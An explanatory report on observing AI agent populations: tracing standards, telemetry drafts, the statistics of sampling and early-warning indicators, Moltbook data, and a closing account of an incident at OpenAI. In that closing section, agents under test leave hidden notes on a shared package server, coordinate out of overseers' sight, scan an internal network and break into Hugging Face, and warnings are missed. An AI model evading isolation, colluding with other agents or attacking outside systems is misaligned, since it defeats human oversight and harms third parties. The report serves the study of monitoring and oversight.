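Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to order spare parts. It asks its language model what to do, looks up the stock with a software tool and then asks a supplier's agent for a quote. Tracing software writes a record of each step, called a span, with the step's start time, duration and result. All the spans for this order have the same trace identifier. Each span except the first contains the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it.

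| Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 ms | 4,000 ms | The purchasing agent handles the order |
| 2 | 1 | 10 ms | 900 ms | It calls its language model |
| 3 | 1 | 920 ms | 80 ms | It looks up the stock |
| 4 | 1 | 1,010 ms | 2,950 ms | It asks the supplier's agent for a quote |
| 5 | 4 | 1,040 ms | 2,880 ms | The supplier's agent handles the request |
| 6 | 5 | 1,060 ms | 2,500 ms | The supplier's agent calls its own model |

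Each program sends its spans to storage separately. Software later collects the spans that share a trace identifier and uses their parent links to arrange them in a tree. The parent links, like the linked orders in the stock market's audit trail, still give the right order when two companies' clocks disagree.

Spans 5 and 6 can join the tree only if the purchasing agent sends the trace identifier with its request. The W3C Trace Context web standard defines a header, traceparent, that carries this identifier, the calling span's identifier, and a flag showing whether the caller is keeping the trace. A companion standard, W3C Baggage, carries other labels. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for gateways between agents and their tools, would use Baggage to pass on the identifiers of the agent and of the user who authorized it.

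Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. According to AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, the MCP version of 28 July 2026 standardized the names under which messages carry the trace context and baggage. Software written for earlier versions may use other names or not pass on this data at all.

If the supplier ignores the header, the tree ends at span 4. The purchasing company then knows that it waited 2.95 seconds, but not why. Even if the supplier continues the trace, its spans normally go to its own storage. A common identifier lets the two companies' records be joined, but doesn't give either company access to the other's.

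### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names and formats for telemetry. The table shows some of the fields that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists for a call to an agent. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Field | Requirement | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
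| Operation, such as a call to a model, tool or agent | Required | Counting each type of activity |
| Model provider | Required | Finding agents that depend on one provider |
| Type of error | Required after an error | Error rate |
| Agent identifier | Required "if applicable" | Following one agent over time |
| Conversation identifier | Required when available | Linking messages |
| Tokens read and written | Recommended | Spending |
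| Model that replied | Recommended | Finding agents that use the same model |
| Text of the messages | Opt-in | Agreement between agents |

A developer can follow these rules and still leave out the agent's identity, because "if applicable" leaves room for judgement. The provider field may name OpenAI when another company's model replied, because several companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's. To estimate how many agents would fail together if one model failed, an analyst also needs the recommended model field.

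Tool calls have their own operation type, and calls through MCP add more fields. In one of Kube Agentic Networking's examples, an agent tries to delete a customer's data. The gateway's span records the tool's name, the MCP method and the MCP session, and shows that the gateway refused the call, but the agent's span for the same call ends with the status "OK". An operator who computed the error rate from agents' spans alone would miss the refusal.

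OpenTelemetry has no fields for the outcome of a permission check, so the Kube Agentic Networking proposal adds fields that record whether the gateway allowed the call and which rule decided it. It also recommends that all attempts at a task share one trace identifier, because an agent often changes its wording or switches tools when it tries again. A search for identical requests would miss these retries and lead to an underestimate of how many further failures each failure causes.

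### Stable or still changing

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has the status "Development", and so does the model-call span in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Only a few general fields, such as the error type and server address, are marked "Stable". The list of operations on OpenTelemetry's agent page also marks chat and embeddings (numerical representations of text) as "Development", although OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, calls the conventions for both mature.

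The conventions have since moved to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*. TrueFoundry, another vendor, reports that the new repository labels them "Development" too. They are therefore not stable, though companies already use them.

Changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions matter to anyone who needs a long record. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes up to May 2026. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field, and every later release changed something else. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing software should keep its old version by default, so old and new names are both in use. The examples in the Kubernetes gateway proposal still use the old name for the provider field, so a count based on the new name would miss them. If an operator upgraded halfway through a record, its counts could jump even though the agents had not changed.

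Coverage is also uneven, because engineers have to connect the conventions separately to each agent framework, the software on which developers build agents. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

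### A draft that counts messages between agents

OpenTelemetry's spans describe the steps of a task. *Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds measures for groups of agents. Wang, Liu and colleagues work at a Chinese government research institute and wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one has no official standing.

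The draft describes collecting data in two places, at a gateway and inside the agent. A gateway can record requests without any change to the agents, but it misses requests that don't pass through it. Software inside the agent can also record its reasoning steps, use of memory, tool results and retries, with times to the millisecond.

Every message between agents would include its own identifier, its sender and its receiver, so an operator could count the messages between each pair of agents. The draft also defines measures of message delay, message failure rate and the number of active agents. With this data, an operator could follow a disturbance from one agent to the next, at least within its own systems.

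These counts would miss the indirect effects agents have on each other. In the power market described at the start, agents send their orders to the market, not to one another, so a wave of buying might add nothing to the count of messages between agents. The operator would have to record orders and prices separately.

The draft's retry count is similarly limited, because it covers only repeated attempts at the same tool call. An agent that responds to a failure by choosing a different tool would probably start a new call, with a new identifier and a retry count of zero.

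Wang and colleagues propose detecting anomalies by comparing current measurements with a continuously updated historical baseline. Updating prevents false alarms from ordinary growth. But if a population loses stability over several weeks, the baseline shifts too, and current measurements may never differ from it enough to trigger an alarm. An operator could keep a second, fixed baseline from a stable period and compare current measurements with both.

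Counting active agents requires globally unique identifiers, and measuring delays requires a common clock. One company can arrange both for its own agents. Between companies, someone would have to issue the identifiers, or the companies would have to agree on a scheme for them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes this as a recurring theme of the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, which included a session on tracing delegation and interactions. She also asks what identifying an agent implies for the person it acts for. Those implications may make companies reluctant to pass identifiers on.

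### Gaps in today's records

Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026) reports that a study of the four most widely used agent frameworks found no lasting agent identifiers and no record of which people had approved which tasks. This is weak evidence, because the article is an automatically written summary of an opinion piece in MIT Technology Review and names neither the study nor the frameworks. Other work from 2026 supports parts of these findings.

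The opinion piece compares the lack of lasting identifiers to a bank whose thousand employees get new badges every day. A week of the bank's records would appear to contain 7,000 people who each worked one day. Without lasting identifiers, an agent ecosystem would likewise appear to turn over completely, even if the agents stayed the same. An operator also could not subtract each agent's usual level from its current reading, as the snapshot method of Bandara and colleagues requires.

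*Right to History* (2026) examines how two common toolkits for building agents handle approvals. LangGraph can pause an agent until a person responds, and OpenAI's toolkit has a setting that requires approval, but neither leaves a history that an outsider could verify. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example in which an agent's log contains a user's confirmation for an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching entry. The confirmation therefore does not establish that anyone authorized the email.

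Missing approval records matter most for accountability, but they can also distort a warning of instability. If a person takes ten minutes to approve a task, the trace contains a ten-minute gap. Without a record of the approval, an analyst could mistake the person's delay for slow recovery in the system.

Zhao also examined a more advanced IETF draft on agent permissions. Its minimum audit record includes the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. Such a log would show that an agent sent 500 emails in a minute without showing whether they went to one recipient or 500.

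An agent's log can't reveal events that were never recorded. Zhao proposes comparing it with an independent record that must capture every action, such as a mail gateway's log. If the gateway delivered 1,000 emails and the agents logged 900, the operator knows that a tenth are missing from the agents' logs. The comparison would also help detect falsified entries.

Some platforms keep too little data to establish what a normal month looks like. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examined one of them, Agentverse, a service that hosts agents. Developers can retrieve only recent log entries, and the service offers no tracing, no figures for delays or error rates, and no overall view of how agents interact.

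Better-equipped companies still lack tools that monitor the whole population of agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026) used published documentation to compare 22 products for operating agents, nine of them for monitoring. None tracked the network of interactions between agents or the spread of failures through it, though the comparison could have missed undocumented features. Traces could supply some of the data, but *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers add custom fields in different ways, which makes it hard to compare behaviour across many agents.

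The right unit to count is also unclear. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that a single model call is too small a unit, while a record of everything an agent does is expensive. Failures can also appear late. Outdated information that an agent retrieves in step 3 may cause no error until step 18. The error rate would then change only some time after a disturbance, leaving less warning time.

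### What sampling does to an indicator

Storing every trace is expensive, so operators often keep a sample. Dapper kept one trace in 1,024. Kovrr, which sells risk-management software, notes that a sample is enough to find a recurring slowdown but not to find out who authorized a particular action. Indicators of instability fall between these two cases because they depend on the pattern of many events.

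Take the variance-to-mean ratio F of event counts, which rises when events trigger each other. Let M be the average number of events in a window and V the variance, so F = V/M. Now suppose the operator keeps each event with probability p, independently of the others. The average falls to pM, and the variance becomes

p²V + p(1 − p)M

The first term is the original variation, scaled down. The second comes from the luck of which events survive. Dividing by the new average gives the ratio in the sample:

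1 + p(F − 1)

At a sampling rate of 1%, a rise in F from 5 to 10 appears as a rise from 1.04 to 1.09. The earlier formula for n, the average number of further events each event triggers, gives 0.68 when F is 10 but 0.04 when F is 1.09. An analyst who forgot about the sampling would conclude that the agents hardly react to each other.

Someone who knows p can reverse the formula, but this magnifies random errors along with the signal. A ratio estimated from W windows has a relative error of about √(2/W). For a rise from F₁ to F₂ to equal three standard errors, the observer needs, both before and after the change,

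W = 18(F₁² + F₂²)/(F₂ − F₁)²

The table applies this to windows of ten seconds. It assumes that even the sampled windows contain many events.

| Share of events kept | F before and after | Windows needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 and 10 | 90 | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 1.4 and 1.9 | about 400 | 67 minutes |
| 1% | 1.04 and 1.09 | about 16,300 | 45 hours |
| 1 in 1,024 | 1.004 and 1.009 | about 1.5 million | 177 days |

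Sampling also reduces autocorrelation, multiplying it by pF/(1 + p(F − 1)). For F = 5 and a sampling rate p of 1%, this factor is 0.048, so an autocorrelation of 0.8 would appear as 0.04. The correlation between two companies' agents shrinks by the same factor if both companies sample at this rate and have the same F, so herding would be practically invisible even with perfect clocks.

### Keeping whole traces

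Tracing systems usually keep or discard a trace as a whole, which changes the result. Suppose every task produces five events within one window, and tasks start independently. F is then 5, because events arrive in groups of five. If the operator keeps 1% of the tasks with all their events, the groups stay intact and F is still 5. If retries lengthen each task to ten events, F rises to 10 in both the sample and the full record.

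Now suppose each task still has five events but tasks start in bursts, which raises the variance-to-mean ratio for tasks from 1 to 2. F again rises from 5 to 10 in the full record, but only from 5 to 5.05 in the sample, because the ratio for sampled tasks rises only to 1.01.

Sampling whole traces preserves evidence of trouble within a task but obscures trouble that spreads between tasks. Agents that react to the same news, or to a price that other agents have moved, normally start separate traces, so sampling by trace would conceal this kind of herding.

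Sampling whole traces preserves the links between events. At a 1% sampling rate, it keeps both a failure and the retry it caused in 1% of cases, whereas sampling spans individually would keep both in only one case in 10,000. A company with a million failures a day could therefore use whole traces to estimate the number of retries per failure from about 10,000 examples.

If a purchasing company and its supplier each independently keep 1% of the traces they share, both will keep only one trace in 10,000. The flag in the traceparent header lets the supplier follow the purchasing company's choice, but the supplier then has less control over how much it stores.

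Selective sampling introduces another error. Suppose an operator keeps every failed trace but only 1% of the successful ones. If 1% of all traces fail, about half of the stored ones will be failures, so an error rate computed from this archive would be about 50 times too high. Once the true rate passed 10%, the computed rate would already be above 90% and could rise little further.

### Counting everything separately

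An operator can avoid most of these problems by counting every event before sampling the traces. A counter needs the same space whether it has reached ten or ten million. OpenObserve lists two standard OpenTelemetry metrics for generative AI, one for tokens and one for the duration of operations. Each operation adds one measurement to the duration metric, so the count of measurements gives the number of operations, provided the software updates the metric before sampling.

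The software's export interval then limits what the operator can detect. If the software exports the counters once a minute, the counts can still reveal a rise in F, and collecting 90 windows takes an hour and a half. To show that recovery has slowed from one second to four, the operator would have to export the counters about once a second or more often.

Counters don't record how events are connected, so they can show that failures and retries both rose but not which failure led to which retry. Separate counters for each pair of agents would help, but 1,000 agents form 999,000 sender-receiver pairs. A practical compromise is to keep full counts for a few types of event and groups of agents, and a random sample of whole traces to show how events are connected.

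### What companies can compute from these records

The table is based on a well-run company that keeps full counts and a sample of whole traces. Some companies have less data, as the Agentverse example shows.

| Indicator | Within one company | Across companies |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-to-mean ratio of calls or errors | Yes, from full counts | Not without combined counts that use the same definitions |
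| Recovery time of these counts | Yes, if the software exports them often enough | Not without combined counts, common intervals and synchronized clocks |
| Further failures caused by each failure | Yes, if retries stay linked | No, if the trace ends at the boundary |
| Each agent's departure from its usual behaviour | Only with lasting agent identifiers | No, because there are no common identifiers |
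| Correlation between agents' actions | Yes, from full counts for each group of agents | No, because each company has only its own agents' counts |
| Spread of a behaviour from agent to agent | Only with recipients and some message content | No |

A company's own records can also look reassuring when the danger lies in its exchanges with other companies. Suppose each message from company A's agents leads to an average of 0.9 messages from company B's agents, and vice versa. One outside event then sets off about ten messages on average, and a small increase in either number could make the exchange grow without limit.

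If neither company continues the other's traces, every message that A receives starts a new trace in A's records and appears to come from outside. If A counted links, it would find that its messages trigger no others among its own agents. Its full counts would show bursts, but A could not tell whether its own agents had helped cause them or customers had become busier.

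## Moltbook: an agent population that changes while it is being measured

Companies rarely let outsiders see their records of AI agents. Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for agents that opened on 28 January 2026, is an exception. Agents post, comment and vote in topical communities called submolts, while people watch. For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected its posts through a public API that required no login.

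*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents take part in Moltbook. An owner runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and installs Moltbook as an add-on. The agent then regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, for example by reading the feed and perhaps commenting. Whoever edits the checklist can therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents within hours.

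### What outsiders recorded

Several groups have built Moltbook datasets for different purposes. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) records when each agent and each link between agents first and last appeared, in order to find coordinated accounts. *Autoreflection* (2026) uses exact times to study bursts of writing. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) used a collector that requested new posts every two minutes. The longest record comes from *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit from January to July 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities.

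| Dataset | Period in 2026 | Agents | Posts | Comments | Time resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 15,083 | 20,040 | 192,410 | Seconds |
| *Autoreflection* | 27 January to 8 February | about 39,700 | 290,251 | 1.8 million | Fractions of a second |
| *MoltGraph* | 28 January to 26 February | 11,874 | 57,465 | 101,500 | Event times, plus first and last sightings |
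| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | about 120,800 | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | Fractions of a second |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January to 14 April | 175,886 | 2.6 million | 1.2 million | Event times, new posts fetched every two minutes |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 January to 31 July | 183,565 | 3.3 million | 17.7 million | Analysed by day and week |

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses a later version of the Observatory Archive that runs to 6 May. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), revised in October, has the most data, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

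The datasets give different counts for the same weeks. The first two rows cover almost the same dates, but one has 14 times as many posts as the other. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach and Beltoft, 2026) has 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days, which is fewer posts but more comments than *Autoreflection* has. The peak is also uncertain. Gautam and colleagues put it at 371,085 posts on 9 February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues put it at 148,897 a day on 11 or 12 February.

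Collectors fall behind when activity is highest. Gautam and colleagues' collector fetched the 50 newest posts every two minutes, so it could collect at most 36,000 a day. They estimate that it caught fewer than 10% of the posts on 9 February, the busiest day in the record, when 50 posts covered only about 12 seconds of each two-minute interval. A count of the fetched posts for that day would be 50 per request, with no variance. The timestamps can be used to recover some of the lost information, because dividing 50 by the time those posts span gives the posting rate.

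### A burst, then constant replacement

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted one post on 27 January, 44 on the 28th, about 400 on the 29th and about 7,400 on the 30th. After the February peak, volume settled at 12,000 to 35,000 posts a day in the Observatory Archive, which runs to mid-April. Di Ciocco and colleagues, with data to the end of July, found that comments levelled off but posts kept declining.

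Most agents were active only briefly. Price and colleagues measured a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last recorded action. Their crawl understates lifespans because it covered only 12 days and missed many posts, but longer records also show rapid turnover. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions had done nothing in the last two days of the data. This measure overstates turnover, since an agent that posts once a week would usually count as gone. In the six-month record, tens of thousands of accounts lasted less than two weeks and only hundreds lasted three months or more.

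*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports a much more persistent core, with 13.1% of authors active on all 15 days studied.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the number of posts on Moltbook and their average content soon became fairly stable, while agents kept introducing new phrases and dropping old ones. Someone who tracked only daily totals and averages could have concluded that the population had settled.

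### Which accounts were autonomous

Outsiders cannot tell how many of these accounts acted on their own. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report that a security flaw had exposed the site's internal data, and that Moltbook had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person ran an account. They conclude that outsiders cannot use public records to distinguish human prompting from autonomy. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* did not check that its accounts were non-human either.

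The evidence from the timing of activity is mixed. Gautam and colleagues found that posts were spread almost evenly over the day. No hour had more than 5.34% of them, so the six busiest hours together had at most 32%. In the early sample that Price and colleagues collected, the six busiest hours had 54.8%, which looks more like people starting their agents during the day. The difference could reflect the launch period or the gaps in that sample.

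An account can act very quickly without being autonomous. The most active account that Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked to the end of their data performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No language model reads a post and writes a reply that quickly, so a simple script or a batch of prepared messages probably produced these actions. A monitor needs to separate such accounts from the rest, because starting or stopping one script can change the message rate as much as thousands of agents reacting to each other.

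### New rules and a new owner

Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and compared activity before and after six changes. The first, a comment limit introduced on 31 January, had no visible effect. The table shows the other five.

| Date | Change | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment falls from 90% to 32% |
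| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | A new agent's first-day actions fall by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there fall by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzles to verify posts, and looser rules on following others | Posts per day rise by 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist that discourages routine posting | Posts per day fall by 48% |

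Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the March fall directly to the new checklist. That is plausible but hard to establish, because every agent got the new file, leaving no comparison group, and posting had surged a few days earlier and might have dropped anyway. Daily volume more than doubled and then halved within about two weeks, with no evidence that the population was close to a transition.

Meta's purchase seems to have had less effect than the checklist. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Meta announced the deal on 10 March and that Moltbook's team would join its Superintelligence Labs. Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands* that it was unclear whether the site would stay open. According to Particle.news' *Meta Acquires Moltbook, the AI‑Agent Social Network, Bringing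 Founders to Superintelligence Labs*, an internal Meta post said existing users could continue for now.

Gautam and colleagues saw no break in posting around that date, though they only inspected a graph. *Autoreflection* found the site still running in July with archived posts unchanged, and Di Ciocco and colleagues could still collect data up to 31 July. Outside monitoring continued after the sale, but it now depends on a company that could end it at any time.

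### How turnover misleads an indicator

Suppose a change of rules or members makes an observable jump by an amount D, while its variance v and autocorrelation a around the new level stay the same. If a share q of the window falls after the jump, the window's variance is

v + q(1 − q)D²

and its autocorrelation is approximately

(av + q(1 − q)D²)/(v + q(1 − q)D²)

If the measured value jumps by two standard deviations, a window centered on the jump has twice the normal variance, and its autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.80. Both indicators rise steadily as the window moves onto the jump, so Kendall's tau is high. Requiring variance and autocorrelation to rise together guards against false alarms from noisier conditions, but it doesn't prevent this one because the jump raises both. They return to normal only after the window has passed the jump, which is too late to prevent the false alarm.

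A new model can also change the recovery time. If agents switch to a model that takes longer to think, a market might recover in four seconds instead of one, and its autocorrelation would rise as it would if the market were becoming fragile. The indicator would be measuring recovery correctly, but slower agents don't necessarily mean that a transition is near.

Turnover can hide a loss of stability too. Suppose each agent recovers from a disturbance at rate k, and newcomers in their normal state replace agents at rate m. The average disturbance then shrinks at the rate k + m, because agents that leave take their share of it with them. If agents stay ten minutes on average and recover in an hour, the population recovers in 8.6 minutes. If the agents' own recovery slows to ten hours, the population's recovery time rises only to 9.8 minutes. The population recovers this fast only while newcomers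 keep arriving. If they stop, a disturbance lasts as long as the remaining agents take to recover on their own.

### False trends from changing satellites

Climate researchers face a similar problem because long satellite records of vegetation combine several sensors, some noisier than others. In *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series* (2023), Smith, Zotta and colleagues simulated vegetation whose stability never changed and recorded it with a mix of five sensors like the one used for a real record from 1987 to 2017. The stability indicators still changed over time because the mix of sensors did. Averaging the indicators across 1,000 simulated places cancelled the random changes in each place but kept the effect of the sensors, which all the places shared. The global averages from the real satellite record followed a similar pattern.

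Noisier sensors raise variance and lower autocorrelation, while averaging more sensors does the reverse. Smith and colleagues therefore treat opposite trends in the two indicators as a sign that the measurements, rather than the vegetation, may have changed. For agents, this check could detect new logging software that adds random errors, but not a jump caused by new members or rules, because a jump raises both indicators.

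The archive's coverage of Moltbook posts also changed, rising from under 10% at the peak to nearly 100% in March and April. Any trend across that period therefore mixes changes in the agents' behaviour with changes in coverage.

### Indicators before the second COVID-19 wave

In the summer of 2020, Europe's first COVID-19 wave had receded and a second was building. Theory predicts that case counts recover more slowly from disturbances as the average number of people each infected person infects rises towards one. It predicts the same slowing for n, the number of further events each event triggers. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues computed ten indicators from daily case counts in 27 European countries in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (2022). None of the ten rose significantly in 11 of the countries, and no more than three did in any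 country. Variance and autocorrelation fell more often than they rose.

Conditions began to change again before the first wave had finished. Case numbers were still falling towards a low level, and this large decline hid the small fluctuations that the indicators depend on. Most indicators worked in simulations that kept transmission low for 200 days and then let it rise slowly. When transmission stayed low for only 25 days and then rose within 50, the standard test for rising indicators almost never gave a warning. Falling indicators could not serve as a warning either, because they also fell when no second wave followed.

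An analyst who started monitoring Moltbook just after the February peak would probably have had the same trouble, because variance would have fallen as the burst faded, whether or not the remaining agents were becoming less stable.

Dablander and colleagues suggest that directly estimating the number of new infections per infected person might be more reliable. For agents, that would mean estimating n while allowing for changes in the base rate.

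### How long a population must stay the same

By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in the recovery rate from 5 to 2 per second, or any fall of the same proportion, takes a window of 70 initial recovery times. The observer needs one window before the loss of stability and one after it, and the population has to stay the same throughout each.

| Recovery time | One window | Two windows |
|---|---|---|
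| 0.2 seconds | 14 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 1 minute | 70 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 35 hours | 70 hours |
| 1 day | 70 days | 140 days |

Moltbook's six rule changes came 3 to 11 days apart. Two windows fit into the shortest gap only if the observable recovers within about half an hour, and into the longest only if it recovers within two hours. Agents that check in every 30 minutes can hardly respond to each other much faster, so anything that depends on several rounds of replies would probably be too slow to measure. For an observable that recovers in a day, two windows would take up three quarters of the longest Moltbook record.

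New language models interrupt a window in the same way. Suppose a population uses models from three providers, and each provider releases a new one every two months. A release then arrives every 20 days on average, so two windows fit between releases only if the observable recovers in less than three and a half hours.

Release dates are also a poor guide to when the population changes, because owners can switch models on different days or not at all. Di Ciocco and colleagues note that outsiders generally do not know which models, prompts or memory systems Moltbook's agents use. An observer may therefore see a gradual shift over several weeks, which is easier to mistake for a slow loss of stability than a sudden jump would be.

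### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to log every change of model, prompt and platform rules with its exact time. These logs take little storage, but owners may not want to reveal their prompts, and outsiders often have to reconstruct the dates of changes. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues could date the redesign of Moltbook's checklist only approximately, from a Wayback Machine capture on 5 March.

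First and last sightings like those in *MoltGraph* also allow an analyst to restrict the data to agents present throughout. This removes the effect of arrivals and departures, but the remaining agents are an unusual minority. On Moltbook, such a sample would over-represent scheduled scripts and leave out the short-lived agents that made up most of the population.

Once the changes are logged, an analyst can restart the window after each one so that no window mixes data from two populations. But the monitor then can't detect instability until it has collected enough new data. For an observable that recovers in an hour, two windows take almost six days, and Moltbook's rules changed about every six days. An update that makes a population unstable may do so within hours, before the monitor can detect it.

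Comparing many parallel groups at one moment avoids the wait. Detecting a doubled variance by three standard errors takes about 75 independent readings before the change and 75 after it. With 75 independent groups of the same kind, each set of readings can be collected at a single moment. If a new rule shifts all groups equally, subtracting the average across groups removes the shift.

Comparing groups also cancels out any danger that affects them all equally. If agents everywhere start selling at once, the differences between groups may stay normal, just as the difference between the two companies' queues looked normal while both queues grew. The method is therefore suited to trouble that begins in some groups before others.

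Moltbook's submolts would make poor parallel groups. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the largest held 63.4% of posts, and 36.4% of submolts contained exactly one post. An operator could create better groups by updating only half of its agents at first. It would have to run two versions for a while and keep the groups from influencing each other, which is difficult if both trade in the same market.

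Change detection works with a single group and needs no fixed window. A common method gives each new measurement a score for how much better it fits a changed population than the old one. To look for a doubled variance, the analyst expresses each measurement x in standard deviations from its usual level and computes

x²/4 − 0.35

The analyst adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. While nothing has changed, the scores average −0.10, so the total stays near zero. After the variance doubles, they average +0.15, which is the information per sample. With the threshold set at the logarithm of the desired mean time between false alarms, counted in samples, the delay is roughly

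ln(mean time between false alarms)/(information per sample)

For one false alarm per million samples, the logarithm is 13.8 and the delay is about 90 samples. A jump of two standard deviations in the average provides far more information per sample (2), so a score designed to detect it would raise an alarm after about seven samples. Sudden changes of rules or members are therefore much easier to detect than a change in variability.

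The samples have to be nearly independent, which means taking them about three recovery times apart. At one false alarm per million samples, detection takes 90 samples. For an observable that recovers in 0.2 seconds, that is a delay of 54 seconds and a false alarm about once a week. For one that recovers in a day, the delay is 270 days and a false alarm comes once every 8,000 years, which is needlessly strict. Allowing one false alarm per 100 samples, or about one every ten months, cuts the delay to 30 samples, which still take 90 days to collect.

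This kind of alarm also doesn't reveal its cause. A new model, a wave of new accounts and a real loss of stability can all double the variance, so someone has to check the alarm against the log of changes. The method must also start from a reliable estimate of normal behaviour. In its first month, Moltbook never went more than 11 days without a known rule change. That is too short to fill even one window for an observable that takes more than four hours to recover.

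## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: who could see the agents interacting

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing set up their own place to talk on one of the company's internal servers. Unlike Moltbook, it was not public. Some of the agents used it to organize a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI held almost all the records of what the agents wrote, but didn't connect them with the attack until almost ten weeks after the first message.

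OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone, each in its own isolated virtual computer. But they shared a package server, which supplies software for agents to install, and they discovered they could leave each other notes on it. In July, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel.

### Early signs and the response

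The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published the same day. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known report |
| Late May | Agents exchange notes, and some reach the internet | One internal team |
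| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | A security tool raises an alert. Responders find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy agent traffic takes the package server down | Responders, who find signs of a break-in on the server the next day |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board on the rebuilt server | No known report |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July and announces an attack on 16 July |
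| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence | Both companies see that they are probably investigating the same incident |

People at OpenAI had therefore seen the agents' messages twice before the attack, the second time two weeks before it. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Extra sensors would not have solved this problem, nor would they have helped the Ohio control room in 2003.

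### Who held which records

OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

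The records of this activity were spread over several places.

| Holder | Records | What these records could not establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing system | Transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning | When most individual actions took place |
| OpenAI's package server | The messages and the times of the entries | Which agent wrote a message, because anyone could post under any name |
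| Hugging Face | Security records of the intruders' actions on its systems | Who ran the agents and why they attacked |
| Modal, a cloud provider | Presumably the activity of a customer's test application that the agents had taken over | Whether the customer or an intruder was responsible |

The last row is partly an inference, because the published reports do not describe Modal's own records. The agents also stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. That company could have seen the uploads but probably would not have known their purpose.

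Hugging Face used a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It later recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), so even the company's account depended partly on records made elsewhere.

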